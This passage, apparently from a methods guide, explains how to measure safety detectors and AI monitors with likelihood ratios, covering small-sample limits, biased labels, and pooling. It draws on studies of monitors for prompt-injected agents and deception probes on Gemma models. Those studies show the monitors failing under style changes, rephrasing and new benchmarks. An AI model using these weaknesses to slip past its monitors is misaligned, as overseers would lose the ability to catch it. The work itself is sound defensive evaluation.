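| Ratio | Estimate | Standard error of the log | Error factor | 95% interval |
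|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR+ | 9 | √(1/90 − 1/100 + 1/990 − 1/9,900) = 0.045 | 1.09 | 8.2 to 9.8 |
| LR− | 0.11 | √(1/10 − 1/100 + 1/8,910 − 1/9,900) = 0.300 | 1.80 | 0.06 to 0.20 |

LR− is much less certain because it is estimated from ten misses, and the term 1/10 outweighs everything else under the square root. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged output has a 7.7% to 9.0% chance of being unsafe. For an unflagged output, the chance could be from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 500.

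Ten times as many safe outputs would leave the interval for LR− almost unchanged. Four times as many unsafe outputs, 40 of them missed, would narrow it to 0.08 to 0.15. Simel, Samsa and Matchar (1991), in *Likelihood ratios with confidence*, used the same kind of calculation to plan the size of a study, and the R function *prec_lr* automates it. Estimating an LR− of 0.11 to within a factor of 1.5 would require about 210 unsafe outputs, of which this detector would miss about 21.

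An LR− estimated from a single miss is very imprecise. *Binary diagnostic tests* describes a study in New Zealand in which two spoken questions picked up 28 of 29 patients with depression. The LR− was 0.05, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.35, so a negative answer could be anything from excellent to fairly weak evidence against depression.

### When the detector misses nothing

Small evaluations often contain no misses. The estimated LR− is then zero, and the formula for its standard error divides by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every cell of the 2×2 table. Suppose a detector flags all 20 unsafe outputs in a test set and 100 of the 1,000 safe ones. Adding 0.5 changes the estimated LR− from 0 to 0.026, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.41.

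That estimate depends mostly on the added half miss. Adding 0.1 of a miss instead would give 0.006. The lower limit is also wrong in principle because it excludes a perfect detector, which would produce exactly this result of 20 correct flags out of 20. The problem comes from combining the half miss with the log-scale standard error. *Compbdt*, which presents an R program for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 intervals for ratios of this kind. The best one also added 0.5 but approximated the score method, which includes every ratio that a significance test would not reject.

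An exact limit needs no added counts. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n independent unsafe outputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 outputs this is 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. For 20 outputs it gives 15%, which is slightly too high. Dividing 15% by the specificity of 0.90 gives an LR− of 0.17, so a detector that caught every unsafe output in this test could still have a worse LR− than the invented detector's 0.11.

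Other methods give different upper limits for the same data, if the specificity is taken as exactly 0.90.

| Method | Upper limit for LR− |
|---|---|
| Adding 0.5, log-scale interval | 0.41 |
| Exact, two-sided 95% interval | 0.19 |
| Rule of three | 0.17 |
| Exact, one-sided 95% limit | 0.15 |
| Bayesian 95% limit, uniform prior | 0.15 |
| Bayesian 95% limit, Jeffreys prior | 0.10 |

The two-sided version, explained in the statistics note *single event*, sets the chance of seeing no events to 2.5% instead of 5%, so its limit is about 3.7/n. Either convention is defensible, but a report should name the one it uses.

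A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what was known about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. With 20 outputs and no misses, the interval depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that priors meant to carry no information gave upper limits from almost zero to 0.133 for such a sample. The uniform and Jeffreys priors in the table are two common choices. Before any testing, each gives a 50% chance that the detector misses more than half of all unsafe outputs, which few people would believe of a guard model that a competent developer had already tuned.

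Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. For a detector, that knowledge could come from the miss rates of similar detectors on similar outputs. But a developer could choose a prior that makes the detector look better, so it makes sense to also report the limit under a sceptical prior, along with the raw counts.

The bootstrap, another popular way to get an interval, draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic for each. But if the data contain no misses, neither do the new samples, and every recalculated LR− is zero. Marill, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Negative Likelihood Ratio Confidence When Test Sensitivity is 100%*, avoid this by finding the lowest true sensitivity that would still produce no misses at least half the time, which is 99.31% for 100 unsafe cases. They then draw the new samples from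 a population with that sensitivity.

For a test that caught all 100 diseased patients and had a specificity of 60% among 100 healthy ones, the new method gave an upper limit of 0.048 for LR−. Existing software gave limits between 0.057 and 0.064, and combining the worst plausible sensitivity with the worst plausible specificity gave 0.073. In simulations, the new method's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 92% of the time. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.05 for the same data, so readers without statistical software can use it with little loss of accuracy.

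### How many outputs to test

The exact limit also shows how many unsafe outputs a detector must catch, without a miss, to support a claim about its LR−. The table assumes a specificity of 0.90.

| Claim | Unsafe outputs needed, with no misses | Outputs to label at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| LR− below 0.1 | 32 | 3,200 |
| LR− below 0.05 | 66 | 6,600 |
| LR− below 0.01 | 332 | 33,200 |
| LR− below 0.001 | 3,328 | 332,800 |

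These are minimum numbers. If the detector misses even one unsafe output, showing that its LR− is below 0.01 takes about 525 unsafe outputs instead of about 330. A detector's true LR− must also be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has an LR− of 0.006, but it has only a 19% chance of catching all of 332 unsafe outputs.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Showing that a false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 safe outputs without one false alarm. A detector whose threshold was set to produce a 1% rate will rarely manage that, so its evaluation should measure the rate instead. Two false alarms among 200 safe outputs give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. If the sensitivity is 0.81, LR+ could then be anywhere from about 23 to nearly 300. With 100 false alarms among 10,000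 safe outputs, the interval for the false-positive rate is 0.8% to 1.2%. (These are Wilson intervals, which *Binary diagnostic tests* recommends for rates near 0 or 1.)

GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in PreAct-Bench, but the rule of three still gives a lower limit for its LR+. If 500 of the benchmark's records were safe, the rule would put the false-positive rate below 0.6%. GPT-5.4 caught 69.2% of the unethical records, so its LR+ would be at least 115. At the assumed base rate of 8%, its precision would then be at least 91%, which is much easier to defend than the published 100%.

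Treating such limits as estimates can lead to mistakes. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 in 250,000 babies. With the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, she had about a 2% chance of having it. With the average false-positive rate implied by their prior and the data, the chance was about 5%. The higher false-positive rate made a serious illness look less likely, so it was not the cautious assumption here. Someone deciding how to respond to a monitor's first ever alarm would face the same problem, and should use the average for that single case.

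Limits also become too pessimistic when they are combined, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a developer tests a detector on ten kinds of harm, with 30 unsafe outputs of each kind, and it misses none. The limit on the miss rate is about 10% for each kind, and so is the average of the ten limits. But the 300 outputs together support a limit of about 1% for an equal mix of the ten kinds. These results still do not show that the miss rate is below 10% for every kind.

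### Adding more unsafe outputs to the test set

Labelling 33,200 outputs to find 332 unsafe ones is expensive, so most evaluators enrich the test set by collecting unsafe outputs from wherever they can and adding a manageable number of safe ones. If they choose outputs at random within each true class, precision changes, but sensitivity and specificity stay the same on average because each is calculated within one class.

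For example, suppose evaluators keep all 100 unsafe outputs from the invented detector's test but only some of the 9,900 safe ones.

| Safe outputs kept | Precision on the test set | 95% interval for LR+ | 95% interval for LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5.0 to 16.3 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 7.4 to 11.0 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 8.3% | 8.2 to 9.8 | 0.06 to 0.20 |

Discarding 99% of the safe outputs has almost no effect on the interval for LR−. To estimate how strongly a clean result indicates that an output is safe, nearly all the labelling budget should therefore go towards unsafe outputs. LR+ needs more safe outputs, but the first thousand account for most of the narrowing of its interval.

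Evaluators often add difficult safe outputs, such as harmless texts that look harmful, which raises the false-positive rate above what it would be in ordinary use. They can correct this if they record how likely each output was to be selected. An output with a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 outputs, so it gets a weight of 50. These are called inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson weights.

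In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used this method to test language models as detectors of money laundering in synthetic bank data. Their full test set had 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 were illicit. They kept all the illicit transactions and 2,502 legitimate ones, deliberately including those that other models had marked as suspicious. On this smaller set, a program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% without the weights. With them, its precision is 0.123%, the same as on the full set.

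Without the weights, the seven language models they tested had F1 scores of 41% to 51%, which might suggest modest skill. After weighting, each model's precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the base rate. At such a low base rate, that ratio nearly equals LR+, so the flags carried almost no information.

Weighting can make the estimates imprecise, however. The sample included all 363 of the most suspicious legitimate transactions, while the other 2,139 legitimate transactions in it represented more than a million, or about 474 each. One extra false alarm among those 2,139 therefore adds hundreds to the estimated total. In tests with conventional classifiers, the estimated F1 was usually close to the true value, but the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 percentage points wide.

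### When people check only the flags

Operators often get their labels from reviewers who look only at flagged outputs. This saves effort, but the reviewers never see the unsafe outputs that the detector missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. If reviewers check the invented detector's 1,080 flags, they find 90 unsafe outputs and calculate the correct precision of 8.3%. They don't find the 10 unsafe outputs among the 8,920 clean results, so an operator who counts every clean result as safe would report a sensitivity of 100% and an LR− of zero.

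Checking a random sample of clean results fixes this. Suppose reviewers check 892 of them, one in ten, and find one unsafe output. It counts as 10 misses, so the estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. This estimate is correct on average, but it is weakly supported because it rests on one unsafe output. If there are actually 10 misses, the reviewers also have a 35% chance of finding none. If they found none, then by the rule of three there could still be about 30 misses among the clean results, and sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

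Reviewers can estimate the number of misses more precisely by checking a larger share of the outputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 920 clean results fall in this range and contain 8 of the 10 misses, while the other 8,000 contain 2. Checking 460 from the first group and 432 from the second takes the same effort as before. Each miss found in the first group counts as 2, and each one found in the second counts as about 18.5. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 9.5 to 6.6.

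Most of the remaining error comes from the two misses with low scores. Checking only the outputs near the threshold would leave the unsafe outputs with the lowest scores out of the estimate, and no weighting can correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. Reviewers also have to select outputs at random within each group, because the selection probabilities are unknown if they follow their own hunches.

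### Importance sampling

Some unsafe behaviours are so rare that even a large sample of a model's outputs contains none. If a model shows such a behaviour once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no examples. Evaluators could write examples themselves, but those may differ from what the model would produce.

Importance sampling draws outputs from a modified version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the modification. Each output gets a weight:

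weight = probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

The average weight of the sampled outputs, counting safe ones as zero, estimates how often the original model produces the behaviour. To estimate a detector's sensitivity, evaluators divide the total weight of the unsafe outputs it flagged by the total weight of all unsafe outputs.

In an invented example, the modified model produces 1,000 unsafe outputs, half of them blatant and half subtle. The detector catches 99% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, so its unweighted sensitivity is about 80%. But if nine out of ten unsafe outputs from the original model are subtle, weighting the sample to match that mix gives a sensitivity of 64%. The uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 610.

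In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied this to TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that were unusually hard to read and for stories that the model was very unlikely or very likely to write. Their program repeatedly cuts off a story at some point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours the rare property. It then combines samples drawn with different strengths of this preference.

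Dorman and colleagues did not test a safety detector, and they describe the study of rare events in language models as being at an early stage. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders often lack. The search needs some measure of how close an output is to the rare behaviour. If that measure is the detector's own score, the search will find mostly unsafe outputs that the detector recognizes. The few misses in the sample will then have very large weights, making the estimate of LR− unreliable.

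### Errors in the reference labels

All these methods assume that the reference labels are correct. When unsafe outputs are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors among safe outputs can badly distort the results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and the labeller marks all of them as unsafe but also wrongly marks 2% of the safe ones. Then 298 outputs are labelled unsafe, 198 of them wrongly. A perfect detector flags only the 100 truly unsafe outputs, so its measured sensitivity is 100 / 298, or about 34%.

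In general, if the labeller marks a share e of safe outputs as unsafe and makes no other errors, a perfect detector has a measured sensitivity of

π / [π + (1 − π) × e]

where π is the true base rate. With the same 2% error, this is 98% when half the outputs are unsafe and 5% when one in a thousand is. Mistakes in the other direction do far less damage to sensitivity. If the labeller marks 2 of the 100 unsafe outputs as safe, the perfect detector still has a measured sensitivity of 100%, and its false-positive rate rises only to 0.02%.

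The effect on an imperfect detector depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

| Reference labels for the invented detector | Measured sensitivity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 198 safe outputs labelled unsafe, errors unrelated to the detector's | 37% | 3.7 | 0.70 |
| 198 safe outputs labelled unsafe, detector flags all of them | 97% | 11.8 | 0.04 |

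The last row is an extreme case, but the direction of the error matters when an AI judge supplies the labels. A judge and a guard model trained on similar data may flag the same harmless texts as unsafe, and these shared mistakes make the guard look better than it is.

Enriching the test set does not help if evaluators choose the unsafe outputs by these labels. About two thirds of the outputs labelled unsafe are really safe, so about two thirds of any random sample of them will be too. Having someone else check every output labelled unsafe is more useful, and the example has only 298 of them. If the second labeller has the same 2% error rate but makes different mistakes, only about 4 wrong labels remain, and the perfect detector's measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

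Medicine has the same problem with imperfect reference tests. *Inferences for Likelihood Ratios in the Absence of a "Gold Standard"* warns that the standard estimates cannot be used in this case. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* describes criticism of treating microscopy as the truth. Latent class models treat the true status of each case as unknown and estimate it from several imperfect tests. For AI outputs, these models would need assumptions about how often the judges and the detector make the same mistakes, which is hard to know.

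### Several outputs from one prompt

Evaluators often sample many responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss others. Treating the responses as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

Suppose the 100 unsafe outputs in the running example came from ten prompts, with ten outputs each, and all ten misses came from one prompt. The earlier interval for LR−, 0.06 to 0.20, is based on ten independent failures, but the detector failed on only one of the ten prompts.

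A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole groups. The medical study *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* had several observations per patient, so it drew patients at random, with replacement, and kept all the observations from each patient drawn. An evaluation of a detector would do the same with prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all the outputs from each.
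2. Calculate LR+ and LR− from this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, the difficult prompt is missing from about 35% of the new sets and appears three or more times in about 7%. The interval for LR− runs from 0 to about 0.33, much wider than before, and even this is only a rough guide with so few prompts. If no prompt produces a miss, the cluster bootstrap fails for the same reason as the ordinary one. The rule of three still works, but it is safest to use the number of prompts as the sample size. If 330 unsafe outputs come from 33 prompts and the outputs from each prompt are nearly identical, catching all of them only shows that the miss rate is below about 9%.

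For agents, the natural group is usually the whole task, since the steps within it share the same goal and context.

### Likelihood ratios for score bands

Evaluators can divide a detector's scores into bands and calculate a likelihood ratio for each, as in the earlier example of smoking history. Simel and colleagues discuss ratios for each level of a test result, and the function in StatsDirect's *Likelihood Ratios* calculates them with confidence intervals. The standard error formula is the same as for LR+, with the band's counts in place of TP and FP.

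Suppose the invented detector flags outputs that score 0.5 or higher and its scores are distributed as follows.

| Score | Unsafe | Safe | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Chance of being unsafe at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 99 | 60 (47 to 77) | 38% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 891 | 3.3 (2.5 to 4.5) | 3.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 8 | 1,980 | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.78) | 0.40% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 2 | 6,930 | 0.029 (0.007 to 0.11) | 0.03% |

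The overall LR+ of 9 describes neither kind of flag well. An operator with little time for reviews could start with the 159 outputs in the top band, which contain 60 of the 100 unsafe ones. Among clean results, a score just below the threshold lowers the odds that an output is unsafe by only 60%, while a score below 0.1 lowers them by about 97%.

However, the lowest band contains only two unsafe outputs, so its ratio is very uncertain. Splitting the data into more bands makes the ratios even less certain. Evaluators should also choose the boundaries before looking at the results, since boundaries drawn around chance clusters will exaggerate the differences between bands.

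Evaluators can treat guards that return more than two labels in the same way. For Qwen3Guard, they could calculate separate likelihood ratios for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", so they would not have to decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

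## Checking whether evaluations are comparable enough to pool

Pooling combines the likelihood ratios from several evaluations into one estimate, which is useful only if the evaluations measured roughly the same thing. If they didn't, adding more of them narrows the interval around an estimate that doesn't apply to any real situation.

Before pooling evaluations, reviewers should compare their definitions of "unsafe", scoring units, label sources, safe examples, thresholds, monitored models, and any overlap with the detector's training data. Differences in any of these can change LR+ or LR−, sometimes severalfold. Many of the examples below come from Abbasi and colleagues' study of hijacked agents, so its design comes first.

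### An audit of eleven evaluations

An agent is hijacked when it obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in the data its tools return, such as an email or a web page. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacking or other abnormal behaviour in records of an agent's actions. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not test on a second benchmark or data source, and the other five did so only partially. Only one of the eleven tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches and may have missed relevant work.

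Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, so they shouldn't be averaged across evaluations with such different attack shares, but these differences don't rule out pooling likelihood ratios. Testing detectors on only one benchmark is a bigger obstacle to pooling, because readers can't tell how much of a good result is due to the detector and how much to the test set.

Abbasi and colleagues used two benchmarks in their own experiments. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings, all generated by Llama 3.3 70B. They also took recorded sessions of five commercial models from AgentDojo, including 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 with no attack. They separately scored another 4,987 sessions in which the attack failed.

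They trained several detectors, from a logistic regression on simple features such as session length to a classifier that uses the full text. They set each detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the attacked training sessions reached. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck needs no training, and they ran it on both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

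The detector mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.879, combined counts of the tools an agent had called with features of its behaviour. On AgentDrift, it caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others, which gives an LR+ of 4.0. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### What counts as unsafe

AgentDojo's failed attacks, sessions in which the attacker did not achieve their goal, show how much the definition of "unsafe" matters. Evaluators could leave these sessions out, count them as safe because the attack failed, or count them as unsafe because someone attacked the agent.

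AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions, 21.2% of the failed attacks and 17.3% of the sessions without an attack. These rates and the number of sessions of each kind determine the likelihood ratios.

| Treatment of failed attacks | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Counted as safe | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Counted as unsafe | 2.5 | 0.69 |

The monitor's verdicts are the same in every row, but under the last definition a clean result is only weak evidence of safety. AlignmentCheck receives the agent's actions but not the data the agent's tools return, so it may have nothing to flag when an agent ignores an attack. A security team looking for completed hijacks should use one of the first two definitions.

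### The unit scored

The invented detector has an LR+ of 9 and an LR− of 0.11 for single outputs. Suppose evaluators instead score whole sessions of ten steps, where a flag on any step flags the session. If errors are independent, the detector flags 65% of safe sessions, as calculated earlier, and 96% of sessions with one unsafe step, so LR+ falls to 1.5.

LR− stays at 0.11. An unsafe session gets a clean result only if the detector misses the one unsafe step and correctly clears the other nine, while a safe session gets one only if the detector correctly clears all ten. Nine clearances cancel out, leaving the per-step ratio of 0.10 to 0.90. Longer sessions would move LR+ closer to 1 without changing LR−. An LR+ per step and an LR+ per session therefore shouldn't be pooled.

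Prompts and responses are also different units. When a model refuses a harmful request, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. A filter that flags the exchange is right if the labels describe prompts and wrong if they describe responses.

### The source of the labels

Labels can come from how evaluators set up a test instead of from what the AI system did. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained activation probes on Gemma 3 models to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. In one dataset, an answer counted as deceptive if the model's instructions told it to lie. In 29% to 41% of those cases, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as they separated actual lies from honest ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar concludes that the probes detect when a model is working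 under instructions to deceive, whether or not it then lies.

Such a probe would look much worse if the labels depended on the answers. Suppose a probe flags all 1,000 answers given under deceptive instructions and 10 of 1,000 others, so its LR+ is 100. If 300 of the first group are true and evaluators relabel them as honest, the probe has flagged 310 of 1,300 honest answers, and its LR+ falls to 4.2.

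AgentDojo's programmed labels have a similar weakness. In 101 of the hijacked sessions, the attacker aimed to stop the agent from completing its task, and the benchmark counts any failure to complete it as a successful attack. An agent that failed for some other reason would therefore also count as hijacked.

Ordinary labelling errors also distort likelihood ratios, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Reviewers should not pool evaluations that use human labels with those that use an AI judge's labels unless someone has compared the two kinds of labels on the same outputs.

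### The choice of safe examples

Likelihood ratios are not fixed properties of a detector, because, as noted earlier, they shift with the mix of cases. The false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of safe output in the test set:

false-positive rate = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

Here each w is the share of safe outputs that are of one kind, and each FPR is the detector's false-positive rate on that kind. Sensitivity is likewise a weighted average over kinds of unsafe output. A change of base rate therefore leaves likelihood ratios unchanged only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

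AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", safe sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary safe sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. The precision figures are from Abbasi and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Safe sessions in the test | False-positive rate | LR+ | LR− | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
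|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 6.5 | 0.26 | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 19.2% | 4.0 | 0.28 | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 2.0 | 0.37 | 3.9% |

The detector, the threshold and the attacks are the same in every row. LR+ changes by a factor of more than three, while LR− changes much less because its denominator is specificity, which falls only from 88% to 61%. Changing the mix of unsafe examples tends to affect LR− more than LR+. If a detector's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85% because the attacks are subtler, LR+ drops by about a tenth, but LR− triples.

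### The threshold and when it was fixed

*Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter of Cochrane's handbook, warns against choosing a threshold on the same data used to report accuracy. In a small sample, the threshold that looks best usually does so partly by chance, so it tends to do worse on new data. The bias is smaller in studies with at least 100 people who have the disease and 100 who don't.

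Two evaluations can also use different thresholds without either being biased. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck running on Llama had an LR+ of 3.8 and an LR− of 0.20 under its released decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks suspicious. With a threshold set to catch 80% of attacked training sessions, its LR+ was 4.4 and its LR− was 0.28.

Even a threshold fixed in advance can produce a different operating point on new data. One of the trained detectors, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tools an agent calls, caught 68.2% of attacks and flagged 4.5% of other sessions, for an LR+ of 15. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, the false-positive rate at the same threshold rose to 73.7%, so LR+ could be no higher than 1.4. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training kept the false-positive rate between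 5.3% and 7.0%, however many names were hidden in the test.

### The monitored model and the monitor's own model

An activation probe is specific to the model it monitors because it reads that model's internal states. Kumar trained the same kind of probe on four sizes of Gemma 3, and all four had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data. When the models had to answer in a particular style, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter one. Results from one model size are therefore weak evidence about another.

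For detectors that read text or actions, the monitored model may matter less. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues reweighted these sessions to match the mix of models among the harmless sessions, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on Llama rose only from 0.930 to 0.940.

The model that runs the monitor made a much larger difference. These are the results for AlignmentCheck's released decision rule.

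| Model running AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Attacked sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 23 | 0.12 |

A flag from Claude is the weakest evidence in the table on AgentDrift and by far the strongest on AgentDojo. Llama may have an advantage on AgentDrift because a model of the same family generated the sessions. In any case, the name "AlignmentCheck" alone doesn't identify a detector, and reviewers should treat the two versions separately.

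### Overlap with the training data

Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, indistinguishable from chance. The detector that combined tool counts and behaviour flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones, so its LR+ was 1.0, down from 4.0 on AgentDrift. The same designs reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the hijacks in AgentDojo were detectable.

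The text classifier had a nearly perfect AUROC within each benchmark, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. Superficial features explain much of this. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. A classifier can do very well on such data by learning how the benchmark's creators made it.

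AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. These figures may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. The experiment also covers only one pair of benchmarks, and they differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the trained detectors to fail.

Probes for malicious prompts have failed in a similar way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On new datasets, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

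One of the better probes, on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 14.0% of Dolly prompts, giving an LR+ of 2.1 and an LR− of 0.83. A probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged no HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of Dolly prompts. Its LR− was 1.1, which means a negative result slightly raised the odds that a prompt was harmful.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the versions from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes seem to have learned the phrasing of harmful requests more than their meaning. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless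 ways, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process. A false-positive rate of 40% or more limits LR+ to at most 2.5.

More varied training data can help. When Kumar added four styles of answer to the training set, AUROC on four other styles averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar takes this as evidence that narrow training caused the earlier collapse. But in that experiment the probe read a different layer of the larger model, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921. The extra styles therefore account for only about 0.06 of the larger model's improvement, and the choice of layer may explain most of the rest.

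Reviewers should pool tests on data from the detector's training source separately from tests on data from new sources. Combining them would overstate how well the detector works on new sources and understate how well it works on its training source.

### Adapting a checklist from medicine

Medical reviewers use a standard tool called QUADAS-2 to judge studies of diagnostic tests. According to Reitsma and colleagues, reviewers answer factual questions in four domains and rate the risk of bias in each as low, high or unclear. In the first three domains they also rate applicability, meaning how well the study matches the review's question. A study of a rapid antigen test in children may be free of bias and still not apply to adults. Similarly, a careful evaluation of a detector on chat messages may not apply to agent sessions.

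The domains translate fairly directly to detectors.

| QUADAS-2 domain | Main concern in medicine | Questions about a detector's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant selection | Whether participants resemble the people who will take the test | Do the safe and unsafe outputs come from the same source, and do they resemble those in use? |
| Index test (the test under study) | Whether researchers fixed the threshold in advance and read results without knowing the diagnosis | Did evaluators fix the threshold without the test data, and did the developer train on any of it? |
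| Reference standard | Whether the method used to establish the diagnosis is reliable | How reliable are the labels, and did the labeller see the detector's verdict? |
| Flow and timing | Whether all participants got the same reference test at a suitable time and stayed in the analysis | Did every output get its label in the same way, and did evaluators leave any out? |

Participant selection is likely to be the weakest domain for many detectors. Medical studies that recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately tend to overstate accuracy, because the patients are often typical or severe cases and the volunteers cause few false alarms. A detector evaluation has the same design if it takes harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. However, Reitsma and colleagues note that randomly sampling people with and without the disease does not cause bias if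 both groups come from one series of people suspected of having it. Likewise, an enriched test set is acceptable if its harmful and ordinary prompts are random samples from one series.

The choice of which results to include can also affect the reported figures. Abbasi and colleagues left out AgentDojo sessions with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the harmless sessions but 3% of the hijacked ones. Claude refused to give a verdict 174 times on the AgentDojo sessions, and the released rule counts a refusal as a flag. Excluding the refusals lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. If sensitivity stayed the same, LR+ would rise from 23 to about 32.

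Reviews of medical AI have not always made these checks. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 such reviews. Only 36 assessed the quality of their studies, and 27 used QUADAS-2. Of the 423 studies with QUADAS-2 ratings, 57.5% were at high or unclear risk of bias for patient selection, 37.1% for flow and timing, 28.6% for the reference standard and 26% for the index test. More than half of the high or unclear ratings for patient selection were "unclear", so poor reporting was at least as common a problem there as a known flaw.

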